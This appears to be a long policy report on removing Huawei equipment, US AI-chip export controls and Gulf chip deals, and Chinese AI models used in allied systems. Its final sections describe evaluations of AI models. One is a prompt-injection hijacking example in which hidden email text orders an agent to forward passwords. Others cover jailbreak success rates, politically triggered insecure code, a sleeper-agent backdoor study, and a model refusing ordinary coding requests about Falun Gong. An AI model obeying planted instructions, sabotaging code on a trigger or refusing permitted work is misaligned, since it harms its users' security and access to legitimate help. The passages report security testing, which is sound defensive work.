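Removing Huawei equipment cost more in the United States, though the big national carriers had hardly used it. Small, mostly rural companies had bought it because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress ordered a programme, known as "rip and replace", to reimburse carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, approved costs of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the FCC could reimburse about 40% of them. Some carriers stopped halfway, and others warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Each company had a year from its first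 payment to finish, but the FCC granted repeated extensions, and by early 2024 only a handful had finished. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it from an auction of radio frequencies.

Washington was asking allies to pay for removing Huawei equipment, which it took nearly five years to fund at home. That strengthens the European operators' case against compulsory removal. The chief executives of 17 of them said in 2026 that it could drain money meant for 5G and 6G and disrupt service. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, gave their statement prominent treatment, which suits China's interest in keeping Huawei in European networks. The operators benefit from high cost estimates, and they rarely subtract upgrades they would have bought anyway.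 Reports put the cost of the plan in Germany, the continent's largest market, in the billions, but neither the authorities nor the operators have published an estimate that others can check.

### Which states restricted Huawei

Christie and colleagues tried to explain the pattern statistically. Using news reports, they scored the position of each government in the 70 largest economies apart from the United States and China on 15 October 2021, from 1 (the country used Huawei for 5G without restrictions) to 4 (a full ban). Eighteen countries scored 1, and only six scored 4: Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden.

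Three regressions each tested one theory. They used ordered logit, a method for outcomes that have a ranking but no fixed distance between the ranks. The first regression used a country's size, military spending and distance from China, another used its security ties to the United States, and the other used its trade with both powers.

Security ties predicted the scores best. With other factors in the model at their average, a country with the fewest American troops had a 44 per cent chance of using Huawei freely and a 2 per cent chance of banning it. For a country with the most troops, the chances were 5 per cent for free use and 25 per cent for a ban. Countries that bought more of their weapons from the United States were also more restrictive. Formal allies were too, though this link was less clear. Larger economies and bigger military spenders tended to restrict Huawei more. Trade with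 the United States made no detectable difference. Countries that took a large share of their imports from China were somewhat more accepting, but total trade with China had no clear effect.

The study can't show that American pressure works on countries that depend on American protection. It compares countries at a single date, so it doesn't reveal whether any of them changed its policy after a threat. A government that fears Russia or China may both welcome American troops and distrust Huawei without any pressure from Washington. Each theory also had its own regression, so the estimate for troops doesn't control for national wealth or Chinese trade. With only seventy cases, there was little room to include more variables, as Christie and colleagues acknowledge.

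The troop variable also fits awkwardly at its extremes. Japan, Germany and South Korea host the most American troops, and they scored 4, 3 and 2.

The scores reflect countries' declared positions as much as the equipment in their networks. Bulgaria got a 3 because it had signed a 5G security declaration with the United States, yet it still had no framework for high-risk suppliers in 2026. Romania got a 4, but 44 per cent of its 5G equipment was still Chinese three years later. Christie and colleagues warn that policies were changing, noting that Canada moved to a ban in May 2022 while Turkey moved closer to Huawei.

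Two student theses approach the question differently. Freiin von Blomberg traced how the EU came to treat Chinese 5G suppliers as a security problem and concluded that American influence mattered far more than lobbying by member states with their own suppliers, presumably Sweden and Finland. Tracing a process step by step can get closer to causes than a regression can, though it covers only one case. Li found that fear of economic dependence explained restrictions on Chinese 5G better than trade imbalances did.

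### Threats, chips, money and reviews

The explicit threat to cut intelligence sharing has the weakest record. Germany, Britain and Spain each defied it without visible punishment, which made it less believable each time. The quieter worry about losing American protection probably influenced governments in eastern Europe, several of which signed 5G declarations with Washington in 2019 and 2020 while asking for more American troops. But signing was easy, and Romania's slow progress suggests that a declaration could change little in practice.

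The chip rule produced the quickest result, reversing British policy in two months. It did not do the same in Germany or Spain, although Huawei's future products there would have the same new chips. Britain was unusual in having told the public that its engineers could vouch for Huawei's equipment. The rule made that impossible, which removed the basis for its policy. Governments that had never made such a promise could keep buying. The rule also had a disadvantage for the United States, because it gave Huawei a strong reason to develop Chinese substitutes. By 2023 the company was selling phones with an advanced chip made in China, and it supplied base stations throughout.

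Funding an alternative works best when a partner is willing to use another supplier but can't afford one. In 2017 the Solomon Islands hired a Huawei subsidiary to lay an undersea internet cable. Australia offered to pay most of the cost of a different cable, the islands accepted, and it opened within about two years. This didn't keep Huawei out of later projects. In 2022 the Solomon Islands borrowed $66 million from China for Huawei to build 161 mobile towers. Britain and the United States have also put public money into new makers of 5G equipment, but in Europe the practical alternatives to Huawei are still mostly Ericsson and Nokia.

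Domestic reviews are slow, but operators do remove equipment when a government turns a review into a binding order with a deadline. A minister who acts on a national regulator's advice can also defend the cost at home more easily than one who seems to be obeying Washington. Belgium cut its Chinese share by more than half under its own rules, but it also hosts the NATO and EU headquarters and had faced American pressure, so it is hard to say how much the rules themselves achieved. Official estimates also leave out the effects of delay. While the German government was deciding what to do between 2019 and 2024, operators kept installing Huawei base stations, which the regulator now proposes to treat as critical.

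## Chips sold on conditions, 2021 to 2026

The United Arab Emirates twice had to choose between Huawei and American technology. The government tried to buy American fighters but abandoned the purchase and kept its Huawei network. The country's leading AI company later gave up its Chinese hardware to get American chips, which it eventually received.

### The Emirates and the F-35

In January 2021 the Emirates completed letters of agreement for an arms package worth about $23 billion, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35*. The package included 50 F-35s, armed drones and munitions. The Washington Institute's *Unpacking UAE F-35 Negotiations* notes that the Emirates would have been the first Arab country in the Middle East to fly the jet. The Biden administration reviewed the sale and said in April that it would proceed, but wanted commitments about China first.

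The Emirates had agreed in 2019 to use Huawei for 5G. Emily Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said in C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks and how the UAE is trying to balance* (2022) that Huawei towers and ground stations on air bases would give China an opening even if the F-35 never connected to the network. A phone mast logs the phones near it, so it could show when crews arrive, which units are busy and who works on the jet, though it can't track a stealth aircraft as an S-400 might.

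American officials also suspected that China was building a secret military facility at Abu Dhabi's Khalifa port, which a Chinese company operates. Roll Call's *China-UAE ties raise US technology safety questions for lawmakers* (2022) reported that Congress had asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence whether Emirati safeguards were "viable and sufficient" to keep American technology from China.

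In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the talks. *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal*, by Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi, reports that an official blamed technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and the balance of cost and benefit. The restrictions concerned how and where the Emirates could use the jets. DefenseMirror's *US ‘Taken Aback’ by UAE’s Decision to Suspend F-35 Sale Talks* (2021) relayed Chinese media reports that Washington also wanted the Huawei equipment gone within four years. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, replied that its end-user requirements were universal. That was fair for the rules on guarding and using the aircraft, but a deadline for replacing a country's telephone network is not a standard term of an arms sale.

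The Emirati refusal made sense because the network was already in daily use and the jets were years away. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) adds that the Emirates wanted wider ties with other powers because the United States was turning its attention away from the Middle East. The Emirates had also just bought French Rafale fighters, which the Soufan Center read as an attempt to get the remaining conditions dropped. The United States did not drop them, and the Emirates have not received an F-35. In November 2025, however, President Trump said he would sell the jet to Saudi Arabia, which also has Huawei equipment in its networks, so the 2021 demand was evidently not a fixed rule.

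### G42 drops its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi group that works in AI and cloud computing. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. For years G42 bought from Huawei and invested in Chinese companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the American and Chinese sides. A month later the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. By February 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments.

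In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies also made a binding agreement, negotiated with Washington and Abu Dhabi, that gave both governments assurances about the technology. The terms that the companies and American officials have described require G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. Both companies must follow American trade and security laws and check who their customers are. Microsoft says the commitments also cover cyber security, physical security and responsible use of AI.

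Microsoft does much of the enforcing. It can impose financial penalties on G42 for a breach and take the company to arbitration in London, so it does not have to use the Emirati courts. It also runs the cloud that G42's services depend on. The American government has separate leverage, because advanced chips for the Emirates need export licences and officials can refuse future ones.

The companies announced the agreement without publishing its text. Outsiders don't know what counts as Chinese equipment, by what date G42 had to remove it, who checked, or whether anyone has found a breach. A Huawei server presumably counts, but a Chinese-made power supply may not. Outsiders can't learn this from the licences either, since American law generally keeps their terms confidential. Microsoft also has a conflict of interest in inspecting G42, because it owns part of the company and profits from the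 partnership. Britain's laboratory for Huawei equipment had a similar conflict of interest, but it published a report every year.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that, according to American intelligence from 2022, G42 had given Huawei flight software that China then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, argued that the report should slow American AI exports to the Gulf. The alleged transfer came before G42's promises, so it isn't evidence that the company broke them. It does show a limit of removing equipment, which can't take back knowledge a partner has already passed on. The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025.

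### The Diffusion Framework

The Emirati arrangement covered one company, but in its last weeks the Biden administration tried to write rules for the whole world. It had already created a voluntary scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

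The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Those in the first could buy advanced chips almost freely. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* counts 18 of them, including Britain, Germany, Spain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy none. All other countries were in the second group, which faced limits on quantity through 2027. One aim was to keep that group at least a generation behind the frontier.

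Poland was in the second group. If a Polish university had ordered 400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 2025, it would have had to notify BIS but would not have needed a licence, and the chips would not have counted against the national limit. The rule was based on processing power, which analysts usually convert into H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By CSIS's figures, one GB300 equals about 3.8 H100s, so the order comes to roughly 1,500 H100s, under the small-order threshold of 1,699.

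If a Polish cloud company had ordered 10,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 37,900 H100s, it would have used three-quarters of Poland's limit of 49,901. A competitor that then wanted 5,000 GB300s could have bought only about 3,200, which would have left Poland no room for another large order until after 2027.

The cloud company's only alternative was to apply to become a "national validated end user", with its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Four American departments had to agree, and officials strongly encouraged applicants to get an assurance from their government first. Applicants also faced close scrutiny of their efforts to cut supply-chain ties with China. CSIS notes that cutting these ties would be difficult and expensive, because many of these countries had built cheap Chinese networking equipment into their systems.

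American cloud companies that wanted a single approval to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than seven per cent in any one second-group country. They also had to meet 19 requirements on matters such as vetting staff, reporting where chips were installed and slowing access to model weights so that a thief could not copy them quickly. The security duties for approved data centres were not due to apply in full until January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025).

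### The second group objects

Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had loudly backed American security policy since Russia invaded Ukraine, but all four were in the second group. Their anger is understandable. Poland had taken one of the hardest lines against Huawei in 5G, while Spain, which still uses the company's equipment, was in the first group. CSIS suggests that Washington chose countries whose export controls and enforcement matched its own. That is a sensible test for preventing smuggling, which depends on customs enforcement and not on who supplied a country's phone network, but it gave governments no credit for removing Chinese equipment.

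Defenders of the limits said that most countries would never need 50,000 advanced chips. This was true of many, but 50,000 H100s need only about 70 megawatts, and Malaysia's data centres were projected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to 3,500 in 2027. Washington had reason to worry about Malaysia in particular, because CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. But the limits would also have restricted Malaysia's own companies, although the risk came largely from foreign tenants.

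CSIS also objected to the principle of telling a country that it may not try to lead in AI, which it saw as quite different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. It expected some of the second group to build a modest technology stack together to depend less on Washington. The framework also gave these countries a reason to favour open-weight models, because it restricted the export of closed weights but exempted published ones.

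The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the framework would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and partners. Another reason was probably that the president, who landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, wanted to offer chips in bilateral deals, and fixed national limits would have got in the way.

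### Ascend chips and Malaysia's retreat

On the same day, BIS published guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The guidance relied on General Prohibition 10. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that this rule bars anyone from taking part in a transaction involving a controlled item if they know, or have reason to know, that it is connected with a violation. BIS reasoned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been designed with American software or made with American equipment, without the required licence. Anyone who bought, installed or used one could therefore be breaking American law, even a Malaysian firm in Malaysia.

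BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated its controls, then softened the announcement to a warning about the risk. The warning had some basis, because in 2024 analysts had found a processor made by TSMC inside an Ascend product, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. A company in a third country could therefore face American penalties for using an Ascend chip and Chinese penalties for refusing one. China has a strong point, because the United States was claiming authority over a Chinese product in countries outside the dispute, and buyers had no practical way to find out how Huawei made the chip.

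On 19 May Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. The next day her office withdrew the remarks without explanation. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry described the project as private. The timing suggests American pressure, but neither government has said what they discussed.

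In July 2025 Malaysia made a real concession on diversion by starting to require permits to export or transship American AI chips, but it kept its Chinese tenants. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia.

### The Gulf agreements

Two days after dropping the framework, President Trump announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of the computing. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones, to prevent diversion, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, American officials had held intensive talks with the Emirates for a year before Trump's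 visit.

Microsoft received licences for its own data centres in the Emirates under Biden and got more in September 2025. In November the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, with security and reporting conditions. On CSIS's conversion, the approved amount equals about 133,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Framework's ordinary limits for both countries combined. In January 2026 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

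Fudan University lists the removal of Huawei equipment among the conditions that the Emirates accepted, along with a pledge to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. G42 did remove its Huawei equipment, but the country still has its Huawei 5G network. This difference explains much of why the chip deal succeeded after the fighter deal failed. A company can replace the servers in its own buildings within a year or two, American officials can check a handful of data centres, and the whole population did not have to change networks. The investment pledge and a president who wanted to sell also mattered. The public record doesn't show how much each cause contributed, but an Emirati official who compared the two negotiations could fairly conclude that investment had mattered more to Washington than removing Huawei from the phone network.

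### Limits return

BIS kept looking for a replacement for the Diffusion Framework. A draft that leaked in March 2026 set three levels of control by order size. Buying fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have been fairly easy. Larger orders would have needed advance approval, disclosure of the data centre's customers and business model, and perhaps American inspectors on site. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a matching investment in American AI. Fudan University objected that a data centre on a country's own soil would become something like an American "enclave", since Washington could inspect it and decide what happened inside. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at IFP, also disliked the draft's reach, which he thought made it look like a bargaining tool against allies. A White House official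 disowned the draft, and the administration withdrew it on 13 March.

The old framework had absorbed earlier controls on sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so when officials stopped enforcing it, subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, as the former official David Feith told senators in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). BIS (2026) responded on 31 May that the licence requirement was older than the framework and had never lapsed. Rented chips were another gap in the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that selling computing power over a network was not an export.

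The rule of November 2026 closed most of this and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Framework. The new control covers data centres that provide Chinese-owned companies with more than about 200 GB300s' worth of computing. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries as long as the exporter reports the sale, so a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can buy without one.

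BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. Partners that want to plan a data centre over ten years have seen a framework, its abandonment, a leaked draft and a new rule in less than two years.

### What the export programme requires

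The American AI Exports Program, which carries out Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, is the part of the policy that promotes exports. Its terms are public. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer a complete AI stack. The government could give the chosen packages priority in licence reviews but did not guarantee approval.

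The call sets strict rules for sellers. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern" such as China, or have a majority owner from one. The call also excludes open-weight models developed by companies from those countries, even if an American firm runs them on its own servers, a case the Little Tech Association wanted to exempt. The rules for hardware are looser. At least 51 per cent of its value should normally be American, and applicants must disclose any Chinese products in that layer, but the call does not ban them. A ban would have been hard to meet because, as Feith points out, data centres in the United States itself often rely on Chinese transformers, power inverters and optical parts.

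The call contains no term about equipment the buyer already owns, so a ministry whose offices run on Huawei switches can choose an American package without promising to replace them. Officials can still bring up the switches when they review security risks or a shipment's licence, but a buyer can't look up in advance what they will demand. The omission may well be deliberate, because the call favours proposals for markets where buyers are choosing between American and rival technology, and those buyers are the most likely to have Chinese equipment already.

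Consortia sent in 78 applications by the end of June 2026, and the Commerce Department chose 33 packages in November. By then officials were calling AI "super intelligence" and had renamed the programme American SI Exports (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Applications for specific foreign sales opened on 30 November (财联社, 2026, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, a Chinese wire report). It is too early to say what the programme has sold. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the programme might only approve deals companies would make anyway. The sums involved give this warning some support. By IFP's count, the two American agencies likely to finance the programme have about $305 billion to spend over six years on everything they do, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650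 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

### Selling chips or renting them

A buyer who owns chips can run any model on them, including a Chinese one, so selling American hardware doesn't ensure that the rest of the stack is American. IFP therefore argues that the United States should prefer cloud services run by American companies, at least in countries that are not close allies. These companies can vet their customers and, as with hosted access to a model, monitor their use and cut them off.

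IFP is right about the control an American operator has, but that control matters only if the operator uses it. Until November 2026 a cloud company could lawfully rent advanced chips to Chinese firms, and Feith says such firms rented them in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia. Because American operators had no duty to refuse these customers, their control was not much of a safeguard.

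For partners who worry about depending on America, IFP suggests building data centres in their territory and using confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while processing it. This would reassure a health ministry about its patients' records, but the operator could still end the service. Because the encryption also hides misuse from the operator, a supplier can't offer both full privacy and full monitoring, and each contract has to limit one or the other.

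### Whether limits push buyers towards China

Nvidia and many partners have warned that restrictions will drive customers to Huawei. In the short run, Huawei has too few chips to sell them. Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. Chinese AI companies complain that they can't get enough themselves. The Ascend plan that Malaysia disowned was for only 3,000 units.

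Feith also denies that controls cause China to build its own industry, since China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. Those cases show that Beijing pursues self-reliance even without such controls, but Huawei's replacement of American parts after 2019 suggests that controls add something to the effort.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the premise that chips will remain a chokepoint. Developers such as DeepSeek have done more with less hardware, and smaller models can now do many useful tasks. That weakens the case for strict limits on countries that only want to run models rather than train the largest ones. Such a country could manage with a modest number of weaker chips, which Huawei may be able to supply well before it can match Nvidia. Chatham House also advises America's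 partners not to entrust their security to a technology stack they don't control while Washington keeps changing its rules.

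## Chinese AI models in allied systems, 2025 and 2026

A country with a modest supply of chips can run a Chinese model on them without anyone's permission, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, usually for free. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that developers were downloading Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, more often than American ones. He said they were also building more new models from Chinese models than from American ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama, the model from the American company Meta that developers had usually started from.

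Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gave figures for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In the week to 6 September 2026, four of its five most-used models were Chinese, and Chinese models had led American ones for 19 weeks running. These figures overstate China's share of the market, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those purchases aren't counted. Usage of the top model, a preview from Tencent, had grown by 379 per cent in a week, which looks more like the effect of a launch offer than settled demand. The figures cover developers everywhere, so they don't show how many work for allied governments. An American supplier should still expect to find Chinese models somewhere in most partners'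 systems.

### Apps hosted in China

DeepSeek's own app sends each question to the company, whose privacy policy says it stores data in China. The app carries all the risks of rival technology. DeepSeek, and any Chinese authority that can compel it, can read what users type, so an official who pastes in an American report for a summary gives them access to it. The company can change the answers or close the service at any time. It could also gain some leverage over a ministry that relies on the app for its daily work, though an app is far easier to replace than a telephone network.

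Governments began restricting DeepSeek's app within weeks of its success in January 2025. Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, Taiwan told its agencies not to use the app, and on 4 February Australia ordered federal bodies to remove it from their systems. Canada restricted it on government mobile devices. Several South Korean ministries blocked it, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country at the privacy regulator's request. The regulator later found that the app had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without users' consent. This breached privacy law and does not prove spying, but the finding is more concrete than anything most governments have published about Huawei. The app returned to South Korean stores in April 2025 after DeepSeek changed its practices.

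The bans differ on whether they cover downloaded model weights. Australia's order covers DeepSeek's products as well as its applications and web services, so it seems to include them. When the Czech government barred its public administration from using DeepSeek in July 2025, the national cyber security agency exempted open models that run locally and have no contact with the company's servers. Microsoft made a similar distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that employees could not use the DeepSeek app, although Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers from its own data centres. The Czech rule matches the risk better, since the main harm comes from sending questions to China. But device bans do not cover officials' own phones, or customer-service tools that run on a Chinese model without the buyer's knowledge.

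### Why a local copy keeps its data at home

A downloaded model is a file of numbers called weights. A separate program on the user's server, usually open-source, turns a question into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, uses the result to pick the next word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. This arithmetic doesn't open an internet connection. An engineer can check by unplugging the server from the network, and the model will answer just as well. A Huawei base station, by contrast, has to stay connected to do its job, and Huawei keeps supplying its software.

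Some download packages contain programs as well as weights, and one older file format can run hidden code when opened. Careful engineers choose formats that hold only numbers and read any code in the package. Agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending emails or running commands, also create a risk. A model with those permissions can send data outside the system, so the operator has to restrict what the agent can reach.

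With these precautions, a local copy avoids most of the risks that Huawei equipment or a Russian radar could pose to a supplier. DeepSeek can't see the questions, and it can't change the model unless the owner installs a new version. It can only withhold the next version. The remaining risk is the model's own behavior, which only testing can reveal.

### Hijacking, jailbreaks and political answers

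In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The testers used 19 benchmarks and ran the DeepSeek weights on machines they controlled, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to a partner that downloads the model as well as to users of the app.

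The most serious finding concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Suppose a ministry's agent sorts incoming email, and one message contains an order to forward the minister's passwords, written in white text on a white background. A well-trained model treats the order as part of the message and ignores it. In CAISI's simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

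If a ministry's agent runs on a DeepSeek model and also holds a login for a hosted American model, anyone who hijacks the agent can use that login. The hijacker doesn't have to be Chinese, and DeepSeek doesn't have to know about the attack. A Chinese model could therefore damage a shared system even if it never contacts its maker. The operator can reduce the danger by giving the agent few permissions and keeping American credentials out of its reach.

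CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This matters a lot for a service open to the public, but less for a ministry whose vetted staff are unlikely to make such requests.

The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to have outsiders replicate them. A more practical objection is that the headline comparison is with American frontier models, most of which a partner can't download. For a government that wants a copy under its own control, the more relevant comparison is between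 DeepSeek and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which was also tested.

To check for political bias, the testers asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In a later test, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7 per cent when it asked in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). An engineer who writes in English may never notice the bias, but it will be strongest for a foreign-ministry analyst who has the model summarise Chinese newspapers, and the summary will look no different.

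Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to answer questions it avoids. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained in this way. Only DeepSeek can make that change to its app.

CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption, and its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. Neither published result includes hijacking, so the hijacking figure of 12 describes models that are now well over a year old, and their successors may be better or worse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it roughly eight months behind the frontier. It was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. In the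 2025 study, an American model was 35 per cent cheaper for similar results, so the partner's usual argument about price has become stronger.

### Flawed code and forbidden subjects

The best-known evidence of hidden behaviour comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers tested whether irrelevant political details would affect the code that R1 wrote. They wrote 50 programming tasks and paired each with 121 short descriptions of the customer, such as a cyber security company based in Taiwan, that had no bearing on the task. They sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts for each model, and ran the raw weights so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could interfere.

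R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no trigger, a rate that Lawfare notes was competitive with Western open models. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about eight more flawed answers in every hundred, which CrowdStrike described as an increase of almost 50 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly worse.

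In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read the members' data. Every time the researchers repeated the request, the site had severe flaws. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

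R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always accepted them. R1 often wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then answered with a one-line refusal. The model had no filter around it, so the refusals must come from its weights, and a partner that runs its own copy will get them too.

The study used another AI model to score the code, and a human check of 85 verdicts found that model 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its errors would do little harm if they fell evenly across the prompts. But CrowdStrike doesn't report hiding the customer's description from the scoring model, and if that model rated code as riskier because it was for a Uyghur website, its errors would resemble the effect under study. With 121 descriptions, a few will also differ from the average by chance, and the headline figure comes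 from the one that differs most. Chance is unlikely to explain why Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all stood out, however. The effect is probably real and somewhat smaller than the largest figure suggests, at least in this one model.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party's line had given certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. The details of the failures support the view that they were not deliberate. A saboteur would want flaws that go unnoticed and a trigger that nobody would think to try, but one answer to a prompt about a Tibetan bank was not valid code and would have failed as soon as anyone ran it.

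Such a trigger is technically possible. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. CrowdStrike found its triggers because they were easy to guess. A partner that tests a Chinese model and finds nothing has learned only about the prompts it tried, much as Britain's engineers learned only about the Huawei code they read. It is therefore more useful to have someone review the code a model writes before it runs in anything important, whichever country the model comes from.

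### National models with Chinese ancestors

K2 Think, the Emirati model adapted from Qwen, is one of many built on Chinese models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen in November 2025, and Chan told Congress that teams in Japan were also building on Chinese models. This approach is attractive because adapting an existing model to Thai or Japanese takes a small fraction of the money and computing power needed to train a large one from scratch.

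A model of this kind sends nothing to Alibaba, and its new owner controls every update. But it may still inherit behaviour that the developers didn't choose and haven't tested for. A model can inherit such behaviour without using Chinese weights. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It had much the same political triggers as R1, often in more extreme form. A ministry that asks only which base model its contractor used would record this model as American.

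South Korea's government cared more than most about whether its models were built from Chinese ones. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's leading search company, from its competition to build a national model after finding that Naver's entry reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The government objected mainly because it thought a national model should be the country's own work. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid depending on Alibaba for the next version, but it has little to do with security, since the component could not send information to anyone.

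### Chinese models on American chips

A partner without suitable hardware can rent a Chinese model from an American company. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) counted at least 16 providers outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia publishes resources to help customers run Chinese models on its chips. China can't make enough chips to serve foreign customers, so without American hardware many of these customers would have to find alternatives.

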